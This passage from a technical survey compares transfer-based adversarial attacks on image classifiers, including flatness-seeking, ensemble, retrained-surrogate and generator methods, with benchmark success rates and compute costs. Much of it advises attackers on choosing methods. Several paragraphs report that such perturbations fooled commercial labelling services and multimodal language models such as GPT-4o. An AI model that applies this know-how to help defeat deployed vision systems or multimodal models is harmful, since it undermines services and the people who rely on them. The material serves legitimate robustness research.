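The coefficients cᵢ cover a fixed interval on both sides of zero. The original settings use 11 points per step, about half as many gradients as variance tuning. In the benchmark, excluding ResNet-50, EMI-FGSM averages 50.9% and variance tuning averages 48.8%. EMI-FGSM scores higher on all three convolutional victims, with 84.7% against 70.8% on VGG-16, but lower on three of the four transformers. Points on a single line sample fewer directions than random neighbours do, which may be why EMI-FGSM helps less against networks unlike the surrogate.

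### Searching for flat regions

A region of the loss surface is flat if small changes to the image barely change the loss. Interest in flatness comes from training, where networks whose weights lie in a flat minimum often generalise better to new data. A similar argument applies to adversarial examples. If the victim's loss surface looks like the surrogate's with its features slightly displaced, an adversarial example on a narrow peak of the surrogate's surface may miss that peak on the victim's, while one on a broad plateau probably still lands on the plateau.

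Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP), from 2022, turns this into a nested problem:

max over x_adv of [ min over n of L(f(x_adv + n), y) ]

In RAP, n is a second perturbation with its own limit. RAP finds n by taking small steps down the loss from the current image, x_adv. It then computes the gradient at x_adv + n, uses it to update x_adv, and discards n. Raising the loss at the lowest point within n's limit tends to raise it at the surrounding points too, but the search for n is why RAP takes thousands of evaluations per image.

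Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN), from 2023, looks for places where the gradient is short. Its objective is

L(x) − λ‖∇L(x)‖

The exact gradient of the penalty involves the Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives, which has more than 70 billion entries for a 299 × 299 colour image. PGN needs only the product of H with the unit vector g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient at x. It therefore takes a small step of length a downhill, to x* = x − a · g/‖g‖, and computes the gradient g* there. The product is then approximately (g − g*)/a. Substituting this gives the gradient of the whole objective:

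g − (λ/a)(g − g*) = (1 − δ) · g + δ · g*, with δ = λ/a

Zhang and colleagues set δ to 0.5 in their tests, so the penalty amounts to averaging two gradients. If the entry for one pixel value is 4 at the sampled point and −2 just downhill, PGN uses the average, 1, so a slope that reverses this quickly has little effect. PGN repeats this at 20 random points per step, each up to 48 levels away.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether flatter examples transfer better. They ran nine attacks on 100 images and sampled 100 points around each resulting example to measure how much the surrogate's loss varied. Flatter examples did transfer better, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 when recalculated from the published values. However, attacks that average more gradients also tend to produce flatter examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of flatness from that of averaging. With ResNet-50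 as the surrogate, RAP's examples were about as flat as those of the flattest attack (0.065 against 0.063), but they transferred at 79.6%, compared with 94.0% for the flattest attack.

### Neighborhood Conditional Sampling

At each sampled point, PGN spends one gradient to find which way is downhill and another to see what the slope is there. Neighborhood Conditional Sampling (NCS), the flattest attack in that comparison, skips the first of these and takes the direction from gradients it already has. As in RAP, an inner minimisation first moves each point to where the attack's objective, the mean loss minus λ times its standard deviation, is low. With the published settings, the algorithm runs as follows:

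1. Set the momentum and all stored gradients to zero, and the step size to 1.6 levels.
2. At the start of each of the ten steps, reset the average ḡ to zero.
3. For each sample i from 1 to 20, draw a random point xᵢ in which every pixel value differs from the current adversarial image by up to 32 levels.
4. Shift every pixel value of that point by 2.4 levels, in a direction taken from the gradients stored for sample i at the two previous steps: xᵢ′ = xᵢ − γ · sign(gₜ₋₂,ᵢ − gₜ₋₁,ᵢ), with γ = 2.4.
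5. Compute the gradient of the objective at xᵢ′ and store it.
6. Add a twentieth of that gradient to ḡ.
7. After all 20 samples, divide ḡ by the sum of its absolute values, add it to the momentum, and move the image by the sign of the total, within the budget.

Only the fifth line computes a gradient, which is why NCS needs half as many as PGN.

Reusing the gradient in the fourth line makes sense only if gradients at points many levels apart still resemble each other. The attack draws new random points at every step, so sample 7 at one step and sample 7 at the next share only their number. Qiu and colleagues reported high cosine similarity between the stored directions and the true gradients. They also tried the simpler rule xᵢ − γ · sign(gₜ₋₁,ᵢ), which moves each point down its last stored gradient, and found that it transferred less well.

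The better rule moves points in a puzzling direction. At the second step, the older stored gradient is zero, so the formula moves each point *up* the gradient from the first step, towards higher loss. At later steps it moves down the older gradient and up the newer one. This weakens the explanation that NCS works because it finds low-loss neighbours, though it doesn't cast doubt on the success rates. The size of the shift matters, since success rose until γ reached 2.4 levels and fell sharply from 3.2 onwards.

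The penalty on the standard deviation is also very weak, with a published λ of about 0.0006 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Among 20 points, none can lie more than 4.36 standard deviations from the mean, so the penalty changes the weight of any gradient by less than 0.3%. With these settings, NCS is nearly a plain average of the gradients at 20 shifted points.

Three groups tested whether NCS beats PGN and got conflicting results. The averages below exclude the surrogate model. The first two groups used the same six convolutional victim models, while Niu and colleagues used three of those and two transformers.

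| Tests by | Surrogate | NCS, 200 gradients (%) | PGN, 400 gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 89.3 | 86.7 |
| Qiu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 93.6 | 90.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 78.8 | 87.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Niu and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Niu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 72.4 | 74.5 |

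With Inception-v3, the first two groups' results for PGN are within 0.3 points of each other, but their results for NCS differ by more than ten points, although both groups list the same NCS settings. Their NCS code probably differs. NCS still matches or beats PGN with half as many gradients in four of the six comparisons, counting the near tie on ResNet-50 as a match.

### Maximin Expected Flatness

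Qiu and colleagues later revised their paper and replaced NCS with Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF). MEF keeps the nested problem and conditional sampling, and again reuses gradients from the outer steps for the inner search. The printed algorithm also begins with a step up the reused gradient, although the text describes a search for low loss.

The abstract of the revision claims that MEF beats PGN by 4 points at half the cost and by 8 points at equal cost, in tests on 22 models. The averages in the paper itself are mostly smaller:

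| Victims | Gain over PGN at half the cost (points) | Gain over PGN at equal cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with standard training | 1.75 | 6.66 |
| Defended networks | 4.03 | 7.05 |
| Other architectures | 1.35 | 6.45 |

The gain of 4 points holds only for defended networks, and no average gain reaches 8 points. The more modest result is still useful because MEF uses half as many gradients as PGN and never does worse on average.

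The 2026 benchmark independently supports this ranking. MEF averages 77.5%, the best of all the gradient-based attacks, and PGN is second at 70.6%. Without ResNet-50, the averages are 75.7% and 68.2%. Nearly all of MEF's lead comes from ordinary networks, where it is 11 points ahead. On the five defences, it leads by 2.5 points on average, mainly because of HGD. MEF fools HGD on 86.7% of images, compared with 75.2% for PGN. Against adversarial training, randomised smoothing and DiffPure, MEF is slightly behind PGN.

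### Guiding each sample by the last one

Gradient-guided sampling (GGS), which Niu and colleagues presented at the ICCV vision conference in 2025, reuses gradients within a step. Each new point depends on the gradient gᵢ₋₁ from the point before it:

xᵢ = x_adv + |p| · sign(gᵢ₋₁)

The random vector p has entries between −32 and 32 levels. The stored gradient therefore determines whether each pixel value goes up or down, while the size of the change is random. The attack averages the 20 gradients and adds the result to the momentum.

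Unlike PGN, GGS guides its samples toward higher loss. Niu and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over purely random points leads to flat regions where the loss is rather low, whereas guided sampling leads to flat regions where it is high. They also tried guiding each sample by the sum of all the gradients so far in the step. That sum soon settles on one direction, so later samples add little, and the success rate on the eight other networks fell to 58.8%, below the 63.7% achieved with random sampling.

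With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same eight victims, the attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Average (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 28.6 | 43.5 |
| RAP | about 2,800 | 46.1 | 0.25 |
| Variance tuning | about 210 | 48.1 | 4.7 |
| Random sampling | 200 | 63.7 | not reported |
| PGN | 400 | 73.8 | 2.5 |
| GGS | 200 | 79.9 | 4.9 |

GGS scores 16 points higher than random sampling without computing extra gradients. It also scores six points higher than PGN in about half the time. With 64 images per batch, it uses 8.8 GB of memory, compared with 8.4 GB for MI-FGSM. However, each sample depends on the previous one, so a graphics card can process many images in parallel but not all 20 samples for one image, as it could with random sampling or NCS.

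GGS is not always the strongest attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its average success rate on the other networks is about ten points higher than that of NCS, but with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it is one point lower. Against the DiffPure defense, GGS has a success rate of 42.1%, compared with 47.0% for PGN. In targeted attacks on networks other than ResNet-50, GGS has an average success rate of only 8.5%, though this is still higher than PGN's 1.5%.

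GGS also outperforms PGN against real services. Image-labelling services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei correctly labelled 60.3% of the original images, 22.0% after PGN and 15.6% after GGS. Niu and colleagues also built examples on three surrogates at once and tested them on five multimodal language models, including GPT-4o. The models' average accuracy fell from 79.2% to 56.8% with PGN and to 47.5% with GGS.

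An attacker can combine the two kinds of averaging, but this multiplies the number of gradients. If each of the 20 samples has five SIM copies, every step takes 100 gradients and a 10-step attack takes 1,000. Adding SIM to GGS raised its average untargeted success rate, including on the surrogate, from 82.1% to 90.1%. Adding DIM instead gave the same average with no extra gradients. SIM was worth the extra computation only for targeted attacks, where GGS averaged 28.4% with SIM and 19.4% with DIM.

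### Does flatness cause transfer?

PGN samples downhill and GGS uphill, and both transfer far better than MI-FGSM. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from averaging over a wide neighbourhood. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows a more direct check because it includes GNP, which penalises the length of the gradient without averaging over random neighbours. Excluding ResNet-50, GNP averages 38.9%, against 33.1% for MI-FGSM and 68.2% for PGN. The penalty alone therefore adds about six points, and sampling a neighbourhood as well adds nearly 30 more.

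GNP doesn't find flat regions. In the flatness measurements that Qiu and colleagues published with MEF, the loss varied more around GNP's ResNet-50 examples than around those of any of the other 10 attacks tested.

*Transferability Bound Theory* (NeurIPS 2024) derives a bound on transferability and concludes that greater flatness doesn't guarantee better transfer. On ResNet-50, for example, the paper's own attack, TPA, reaches flatter regions than PGN, as measured by the change in the loss (2.71 against 2.93) and by a gradient-based measure (0.18 against 0.37), but TPA's examples transfer less well in the same tests.

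Zhang and colleagues raise a more specific objection, which they call deceptive flatness. They distinguish two kinds of flatness. Zeroth-order flatness, which RAP optimises for, means that the loss throughout the neighbourhood stays close to the loss at the centre. First-order flatness, which PGN optimises for, means that the gradient is small throughout the neighbourhood. An attack that uses only gradients may settle on a small flat patch with steep slopes just beyond it, so a slight difference between surrogate and victim can make the example fail.

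Their remedy, the Adversarial Flatness Attack (AFA), penalises both kinds of sharpness. It computes four gradients for each sample, g₀ at the sample and g₁ to g₃ at three points nearby, and combines them as

g₀ + λ[β(g₁ − g₀) + (1 − β)(g₃ − g₂)] + g₁ + g₂ + g₃

The bracket holds the two flatness terms. Zhang and colleagues added the last three gradients because the combined direction could otherwise turn against the attack after about seven steps, and this raised success considerably. But with their settings of β = 0.5 and λ of about 0.003, the flatness terms change the weight of each gradient by less than 0.2%, so AFA is almost exactly a plain sum of 80 gradients per step. AFA beats PGN but uses twice the computation, and PGN was not tested with the same 800 evaluations. The results therefore can't show that avoiding deceptive flatness explains the improvement.

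The theory behind AFA also shows how far flatness can go. Rewritten for the ordinary loss, its main inequality is

victim's average loss near x_adv ≥ surrogate's loss at x_adv − Ψ − D

Ψ measures sharpness on the surrogate, and D is the largest difference between the surrogate's and the victim's losses in the neighbourhood. The attack can raise the surrogate's loss and reduce Ψ, but it doesn't control D. If the victim differs greatly from the surrogate, the inequality guarantees almost nothing, even if the surrogate's loss is flat there.

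Qiu and colleagues reply with a theorem about average-case flatness, which concerns the expected change in the loss over random neighbours instead of the largest change. They prove that better average-case flatness reduces the discrepancy between models, which gives attackers a reason to prefer flat regions when everything else is equal. The theorem doesn't contradict the NeurIPS result, because a flatter example can still transfer worse if its loss is lower or if it lies where the two networks disagree.

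In the paper's own measurements on ResNet-50, the version of MEF that uses half the compute is slightly flatter in loss than the full version (2.20 against 2.34), and loss flatness is what the theorem concerns. Yet the full version transfers about five points better. It also has the lower gradient measure (0.10 against 0.26), so the loss alone may be the wrong thing to measure. Success on several held-out networks is a safer guide for choosing an attack than any of these flatness scores.

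### How many samples are enough

In published ablations, as in the noise model, the first few samples matter most. For MEF, using 20 samples per step instead of 5 adds 6.4 points, and little of that gain comes after the 15th sample. An attacker who stops at 15 does a quarter less computation and succeeds nearly as often. Qiu and colleagues found that NCS kept improving as they added samples, but they chose 20 to limit computation.

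The gain per gradient also declines from one attack to the next. In the tests by Niu and colleagues, random sampling uses 190 more gradients than MI-FGSM and gains 35 points, or about 18 points per hundred gradients. PGN uses another 200 gradients and gains ten more points, or about five per hundred. AFA doubles the count again to 800. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it gains five points over PGN from Inception-v3 and three from ResNet-50, or about one per hundred. Part of that last decline is unavoidable because PGN already succeeds on almost 90% of images in those tests. GGS gains 16 points over random sampling with the same number of gradients, so an attacker who already uses 20 samples per step should improve where those samples are taken before adding more.

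## Many surrogates, retrained surrogates and generators

Averaging gradients over nearby points removes details that vanish when the image changes slightly, but not the effects of the network's architecture and training, which are present at every point. An ensemble attack averages over several networks instead, so that effects specific to one network partly cancel. Other attackers prepare a network in advance, either a surrogate whose gradients transfer better or a generator that outputs perturbations without computing gradients.

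### One gradient per model per step

An ensemble attack can combine its n surrogates at different points in the calculation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, average the logits zᵢ(x), the networks' scores before conversion to probabilities. The loss is then

L((1/n) Σ zᵢ(x), y)

Other attacks average the n losses, or the predicted probabilities, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did in 2016.

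Whether an attack averages the surrogates' losses, logits or probabilities affects how much each surrogate counts. Suppose there are two classes. Surrogate A gives the correct class a logit 4 higher than the wrong one, while surrogate B gives it a logit 2 lower and so mislabels the image. The cross-entropy gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class, which is 0.018 for A and 0.88 for B. Averaging the losses therefore gives B about 49 times the weight of A, although only A still needs to be fooled. Averaging the logits gives the correct class a lead of 1, and both surrogates get the same weight, 0.27. Averaging the probabilities gives B about six times the weight of A.

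None of these options saves computation, because the input gradient is always a sum with one term per surrogate. Each surrogate added to a ten-step attack therefore adds ten gradient evaluations per image.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests a plain ensemble attack with momentum, using ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates. The published average success rate of 66.8% includes the four surrogates as victims. On the other nine victims the average is 52.2%, compared with 27.7% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone, so using four times as many gradients nearly doubles the success rate. But BPA, which edits the backward pass of a single ResNet-50, averages 54.6% on the same nine victims with ten gradients. An attacker who can edit the surrogate should try BPA before adding three more surrogates.

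### Which surrogates, and how many

Finding a flatter region doesn't narrow the gap between the surrogate's loss and the victim's, but choosing better surrogates can. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, make this precise by treating the victim as a random draw from a distribution of networks. They bound the attack's expected failure on victims by the sum of three parts:

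- its average failure on the surrogates
- a penalty for sharpness
- a penalty for the discrepancy between the distributions of surrogates and victims

Bounds of this type, called PAC-Bayes bounds, usually have no discrepancy term because they assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Here the cases are networks, and the victim may come from a different distribution than the surrogates, as when the victim is a vision transformer and the surrogates are ResNets. An attacker can't measure the discrepancy with an unknown victim, and so can't use the bound to work out how many surrogates are enough. The bound does support using surrogates that differ in architecture, and in weights within each architecture. DRAP, the attack that Zheng and colleagues derive from the bound, runs a search like RAP's for each surrogate, which requires more gradient computations.

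Yang and colleagues show how much the choice matters in practice. They attacked eight victims with momentum, ten steps and ε = 16, using a different set of four surrogates each time:

| Four surrogates | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| The set used in several earlier papers | 45.2 |
| Four VGGs | 65.6 |
| Four dual-path networks | 73.0 |
| Four ResNets | 73.3 |
| Four DenseNets | 76.5 |
| One from each of these families | 78.5 |

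Every row uses 40 gradient evaluations per image. The VGG and DenseNet averages are slightly inflated because one victim in each is also a surrogate. Even so, replacing the usual set of surrogates with a mixed one gained 33 points with no extra gradient evaluations.

A surrogate helps most when it has the same type of architecture as the victim. Attacks built on three convolutional surrogates fooled DeiT-B, a vision transformer, on 58.8% of images. Adding a ResNet-50 to the pool raised this to 63.7%, whereas adding the transformer CaiT-S raised it to 93.8%. Success on the two convolutional victims stayed above 94% throughout.

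Four fixed surrogates averaged 72.6% on a slightly different set of eight victims, and all 20 available models averaged 93.2% with five times the computation. The gains slowed as the ensemble grew. Yang and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Black Box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) as further evidence that a few surrogates perform far worse than a large collection.

### Drawing new surrogates at every step

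The Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA), which Yang and colleagues propose, gets most of the benefit of 20 surrogates at the price of four. At each step it

1. draws m models at random from a pool of s,
2. averages their logits and computes the gradient of the loss,
3. adds the gradient to the momentum and moves the image as in MI-FGSM.

SEA differs from an ordinary ensemble only in its random draw. With m = 4 and ten steps, it takes 40 gradient evaluations per image, regardless of pool size. The main tests used a pool of 20 public networks from eight architecture families. The attacker doesn't have to train anything, whereas CSA requires 278 hours of preparation.

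SEA works because of momentum, which lets a model drawn at the third step still influence the tenth. The expected number of different models that take part in an attack of T steps is

s · (1 − (1 − m/s)ᵀ)

which is 17.9 for s = 20, m = 4 and T = 10. Some models come up more often than others, so the accumulated gradient is roughly an average over 14 equally weighted models. As with averaging over nearby points, averaging over k models shrinks the part peculiar to each gradient by a factor of √k, if those parts are independent. That factor is 2 for four fixed models, about 3.8 for SEA and 4.5 for all 20. The measured success rates follow the same order, at 72.6%, 88.4% and 93.2%.

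Two smaller experiments support this account. In the first, success against four defences averaged 30.8% with three surrogates. Drawing three per step from a pool of four raised it to 35.1%, and using all four at every step reached only 35.2%. In the second, SEA drew two models per step from the 20. Independent draws gave 83.5%, and using each model exactly once gave 85.5%. Both versions use half as many gradients as an attack using four fixed models and beat it by more than ten points. A rule that learned which models to pick reached 83.0%, no better than random selection.

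Yang and colleagues also attribute the benefit to the similarity between gradients, but their evidence is weak. The cosine similarities they report are all between 0.002 and 0.007, and those for pools of three and four models differ by less than 0.001.

SEA also combines with other attacks:

| Base attack | Gradients with four models | Four fixed (%) | Four drawn from 20 (%) | All 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
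| Momentum | 40 | 72.6 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| DIM | 40 | 86.5 | 90.6 | 96.8 |
| Variance tuning | 840 | 85.9 | 91.9 | 96.4 |
| PGN | 1,600 | 92.9 | 95.9 | 97.6 |

SEA with plain momentum beats variance tuning on four fixed models, even though variance tuning needs 21 times as many gradients. For 1,000 images, variance tuning took 113.7 minutes, also about 21 times as long as the 5.4 minutes for momentum on four fixed models. DIM on four fixed models also beats variance tuning, without drawing models at random. The benefit of drawing models shrinks as the base attack improves, from 15.8 percentage points with momentum to 3.0 with PGN. The 8.5% in the abstract is the average gain, in percentage points, across eight base attacks.

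The four fixed models in this comparison were not an especially good set. On the six victims in both sets of tests, they averaged 66.7%, compared with 71.9% for the mixed set of four families and 85.3% for SEA. Careful selection therefore closes about a quarter of the gap to SEA.

Drawing from a pool of four surrogates helps less. With the usual four and momentum, drawing three per step matched using all four, at 45.2%, and drawing two gave 44.4% with half as many gradients. With PGN, drawing two lowered the average more, from 84.0% to 80.8%. SEA helped more in targeted attacks. Across four adversarially trained victims, attacks using three fixed models produced the chosen class on 22.1% of images, while drawing three from four raised this to 33.1% in about the same time.

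In tests on 100 images per model, SEA changed the label given by the multimodal model Qwen on 52 images and the label given by ChatGLM on 50. An attack using four fixed models changed 40 and 39. With samples this small, much of the difference could be due to chance, but both results are in the same direction as those of the larger tests.

### Holding twenty models

The gradient count doesn't include the memory needed to keep the pool loaded. Yang and colleagues loaded all their models before the attack began. Four of them take up 0.96 GB, and they estimate that 20 would take about a fifth of a 24 GB card's memory. This is modest compared with the memory needed to compute gradients, since SEA's total memory use peaked at 14.1 GB.

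An attacker with less memory can load each model when its turn comes. Loading took 3.7 seconds per model on average, so replacing all four models at each of the nine later steps adds 3.7 × 4 × 9 = 133 seconds. This estimate assumes that the attacker puts all 1,000 images through each step, then stores them and their momentum before drawing the next models. An attacker who instead finishes one batch before starting another has to reload the models for every batch, and with 50 batches the extra time grows to almost two hours.

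### More elaborate ways to combine four models

Several attacks keep the same surrogates throughout but combine their gradients with more care. SVRE corrects the average gradient for the variance between models. AdaEA adjusts each model's weight and filters out directions on which the models disagree. SMER attacks the models one at a time and learns their weights by reinforcement learning. CWA looks for flat regions where the peaks of the different losses lie close together. Yang and colleagues ran all of them with momentum on four fixed models and compared them with SEA:

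| Attack | Average success (%) | Minutes for 1,000 images | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 88.4 | 5.9 | 14.1 |
| SMER | 80.4 | 92.9 | 21.9 |
| SVRE | 79.8 | 36.8 | 15.5 |
| AdaEA | 73.8 | 88.7 | 19.1 |
| CWA | 73.2 | 9.1 | 20.1 |

SEA is between 1.5 and 16 times as fast as the others and beats the best of them by eight points. Its advantage comes from access to 16 more models, so the table doesn't show that simple averaging is the best way to combine a given set of models. When both used the same four models, simple averaging scored 72.6%, about eight points below SMER.

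The benchmark provides much weaker evidence for the elaborate methods. On the nine victims that are not surrogates, plain averaging scores 52.2%, AdaEA 52.6%, SMER 51.7%, SVRE 51.4% and CWA 43.2%. Wang and colleagues write that adaptive methods outperform equal weights, but their own results show no meaningful gain.

The running times also conflict. AdaEA took 16 times as long as plain averaging in tests by Yang and colleagues, but only about three times as long in tests by Zou and colleagues, who used different surrogates. The method's running time depends on the code and the models, so neither ratio is safe to apply elsewhere.

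NAMEA, by Zou and colleagues, is the best supported of the elaborate ensembles. It builds on the observation that convolutional networks and transformers rely on different parts of an image. When Zou and colleagues replaced the areas that mattered most to ResNet-18 with noise, accuracy fell by up to 30% on other convolutional networks but by less than 10% on transformers. In each inner round, NAMEA computes one gradient on the whole image and another after hiding the area that matters most to the surrogate. It merges the two kinds of gradient at the end of the step.

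With momentum, ε = 8, and two transformers and two convolutional networks as surrogates, NAMEA averaged 60.8% over 17 victims, compared with 51.2% for SMER and 42.6% for plain averaging. Dropping the gradients from hidden images lowered NAMEA's average by 9.2 points. But NAMEA computes eight times as many gradients as plain averaging, and Zou and colleagues didn't compare it with a larger pool of models. SEA is probably the better first choice for an attacker who can download 20 networks.

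### One network in place of many

If few suitable models are available, an attacker can make variants of a single one. Ghost Networks applies dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and randomly rescales the skip connections. These variants need no training, and an attack that uses a new one at each step computes no extra gradients. Large Geometric Vicinity (LGV) continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves several versions during training, and attacks them in random order. More Bayesian Attack (MBA) uses a single fine-tuning run to estimate a probability distribution over the weights, then attacks several networks sampled from it.

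The benchmark lists these methods alongside ensembles of four real networks. For a fair comparison, the averages below again leave out ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The last row is DRA, a retrained surrogate.

| Attack | Networks to start from | Preparation | Average on nine victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | none | 27.7 |
| Ghost Networks | 1 | none | 30.1 |
| LGV | 1 | further training | 44.4 |
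| Plain ensemble | 4 | none | 52.2 |
| BPA | 1 | none | 54.6 |
| MBA | 1 | fine-tuning | 63.0 |
| DRA | 1 | fine-tuning | 82.2 |

Ghost Networks adds very little, partly because it reaches an oddly low 9.9% against Swin, where plain MI-FGSM reaches 28.1%. Without Swin, it leads MI-FGSM by about five points. Yang and colleagues found a larger benefit when they made ghosts of four real surrogates, which raised the average from 45.2% to 53.3% and the time for 1,000 images from 5.4 to 7.2 minutes.

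LGV provides about two thirds of the plain ensemble's gain over MI-FGSM. If it attacks one saved version per step, it needs ten gradients per image instead of the ensemble's 40, but it requires extra training first. MBA beats the plain ensemble by 11 points, so attacking several versions of one network can work better than attacking four different networks. The number of gradients MBA needs per image depends on how many sampled networks it attacks at each step.

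### Retraining the surrogate

Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) uses its one-off computation to improve a single surrogate. It fine-tunes the network with the usual classification loss plus a penalty that is large when the network's gradients differ in direction from those that make an image more typical of its class. An attack on such a surrogate should push the image away from what its class generally looks like, which ought to affect any accurate victim.

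Fine-tuning leaves the architecture unchanged, so a ten-step attack on the new ResNet-50 takes as many operations as before. In the benchmark, DRA's average success rate is 86.4%, or 85.8% without ResNet-50, compared with 33.1% for MI-FGSM on the original weights. Of the untargeted attacks tested, DRA also has the highest success rates against the adversarially trained network (70.8%) and randomised smoothing (85.7%). OPS has a higher average, 90.4% without ResNet-50, but computes many gradients per step.

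Retraining alone doesn't guarantee a good surrogate. Meta-Transfer Attack (MTA) trains a new surrogate so that examples made on it fool a set of existing networks. It averages 45.2% on the twelve victims other than ResNet-50, compared with 42.1% for SGM, which adds one multiplication per residual block. Model Alignment fine-tunes the surrogate to agree with a second, independently trained network and averages 63.6%, compared with 64.0% for BPA, which requires no training.

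DRA's results vary greatly between studies. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) combined it with PGD, which has no momentum. Average success over ten victims rose only from 13.4% to 20.5%, and success on three of them fell. On Swin, DRA scored 10.5% in these tests and 86.4% in the benchmark. Other attacks also scored lower in these tests than in the benchmark, but the difference was much smaller. MI-FGSM, for example, scored 18.9% on Swin, compared with 28.1% in the benchmark. The fine-tuned weights or the attack settings probably differ. Anyone who downloads a retrained surrogate should therefore test it on a few local networks before relying on the benchmark's figure.

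### Adapting the surrogate to each batch

The same 2026 paper introduces BMAT, which retrains the surrogate during the attack and also learns a starting perturbation. It works in two phases.

1. For several rounds, BMAT starts from the current initial perturbation and takes a few inner steps. Each inner step changes the image to raise the loss and changes the surrogate's weights to lower it, while a second loss term keeps the surrogate accurate on clean images. After each round, BMAT updates the initial perturbation according to how well the result fools a second network.
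2. An ordinary iterative attack starts from the learned perturbation. In the faster version, it uses the original surrogate.

BMAT restores the original weights for every batch, so it repeats the extra computation each time. One backward pass gives the gradients for both the image and the weights, but it takes about one and a half times as much arithmetic as a pass for the image alone.

Updating the initial perturbation is harder. The attacker needs to know how a change in the starting point affects the end of the inner attack. Storing and differentiating every inner step would take too much memory, so BMAT instead solves a linear system

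H · h = v

where H is the Hessian of the inner objective and v is the gradient on the second network. A method called conjugate gradients finds h without ever writing out H, but it needs products of H with a vector, and those take further passes.

Liu and colleagues compare BMAT with PGD, treating BMAT's three rounds of ten inner steps plus ten final steps as equal in computation to 40 steps of PGD. This count omits the passes for the linear system and the second network. Average success over ten victims is 18.6% for BMAT and 13.7% for PGD, a gain of about five percentage points. The paper gives the gain as 41.45% because it measures improvement relative to each baseline rate.

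PGD is also a weak baseline, since MI-FGSM reaches 20.9% on the same victims with its usual ten gradients. Adding BMAT to MI-FGSM raises this to 29.2%, and adding SGM instead, which takes almost no extra computation, raises it to 28.5%. Adding both raises it to 34.5%, so BMAT may still be worthwhile for an attacker who has already applied the methods that need little computation.

More rounds and inner steps increase BMAT's average runtime from 1.96 to 2.91 seconds, while its relative gain in success grows from 21.2% to 35.3%. These runtimes are all for BMAT, so they don't measure its overhead over a plain attack. In a direct comparison with DIM and momentum, the plain attack took 0.35 seconds per image and averaged 39.5% success, while the fast version of BMAT took 1.49 seconds and averaged 46.5%. Memory use tripled, from 399 MB to 1,201 MB. Gaining seven points for about four times the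 running time is reasonable for some attackers, but the overhead is not negligible.

### Generators

A generator G is a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation. Attacking a new picture then takes one forward pass through G and a clip to the budget, with no gradient evaluation at all:

x_adv = Clip(x + G(x))

The attacker computes gradients only while training the generator G. For each training image x, the attacker computes the surrogate's loss on x + G(x), then backpropagates it through the surrogate and then through G to update G's weights.

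Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (LTP) trains its generator to maximise the difference between the surrogate's internal features for the original and altered images. It is the strongest of the seven generation-based methods in the benchmark, averaging 75.1%. Without ResNet-50, it averages 87.5% on networks with standard training but only 52.7% on defences.

AdvGAN, an older method, trains its generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell altered images from real ones. During training, GE-AdvGAN replaces the surrogate's gradient with an average over several copies of the image with altered frequencies. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generalises this method by letting the training gradient come from any of twelve existing attacks, including momentum, DIM and NAA. The best version improves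 average success by 47.8 points over AdvGAN and 5.9 over GE-AdvGAN.

The trained generator processes 2,217.7 images per second, or one every 0.45 milliseconds. This speed excludes training, which Jin and colleagues list as a time-consuming drawback of GE-AdvGAN. The original GE-AdvGAN has an average success rate of 52.2% in the benchmark, well below LTP. It is also below BPA, which averages 66.5% with ten gradients and no training.

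### When preparation pays for itself

Let O be the one-off training time, t_g the generator's time per image and t_i that of an iterative attack. For M images, the generator takes O + M·t_g and the iterative attack takes M·t_i. The two are equal at

M* = O / (t_i − t_g)

If training a generator takes ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, and the iterative attack takes 0.5 seconds per image, the generator breaks even after 36,000 / 0.5 = 72,000 images, ignoring its own running time. Including that time, at 0.45 milliseconds per image, raises the break-even point by only 65 images, so making a fast generator faster has almost no benefit for anyone who also has to train it.

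The speed of the alternative matters far more. The next table keeps the assumed ten hours of training and uses the speeds that Niu and colleagues measured for three iterative attacks on ResNet-50:

| Iterative attack | Seconds per image | Break-even number of images |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.023 | about 1,600,000 |
| PGN | 0.40 | about 90,000 |
| RAP | 4.0 | about 9,000 |

The right row depends on the success rate the attacker wants. MI-FGSM is far weaker than LTP, so its break-even point is of little use for judging LTP. PGN is closer, with 68.2% in the benchmark compared with LTP's 73.0%, both without ResNet-50. Spread over the 1,000 images of a typical test set, ten hours of training would add 36 seconds per image, far more than any of these attacks takes.

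Gradient counts lead to a similar conclusion without assuming a training time. Training a generator for one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes at least 1.2 million gradient evaluations on the surrogate, enough to attack 120,000 images with MI-FGSM or 3,000 with PGN. Updating the generator takes more computation, and a method such as GE-AdvGAN needs several surrogate gradients per training image.

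The same formula applies to a retrained surrogate, with t_g replaced by the time of the attack that uses it. If fine-tuning also took ten hours and let an attacker use MI-FGSM instead of PGN, the time saved would exceed the fine-tuning time after about 95,000 images. As with CSA's saved versions, these thresholds no longer apply once someone publishes the trained weights.

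## Transfer attacks compared with query-based attacks

The success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the surrogate model resembles the victim model. A query-based attack avoids this weakness by testing images on the victim itself, but the attacker must send many altered images for each one that works.

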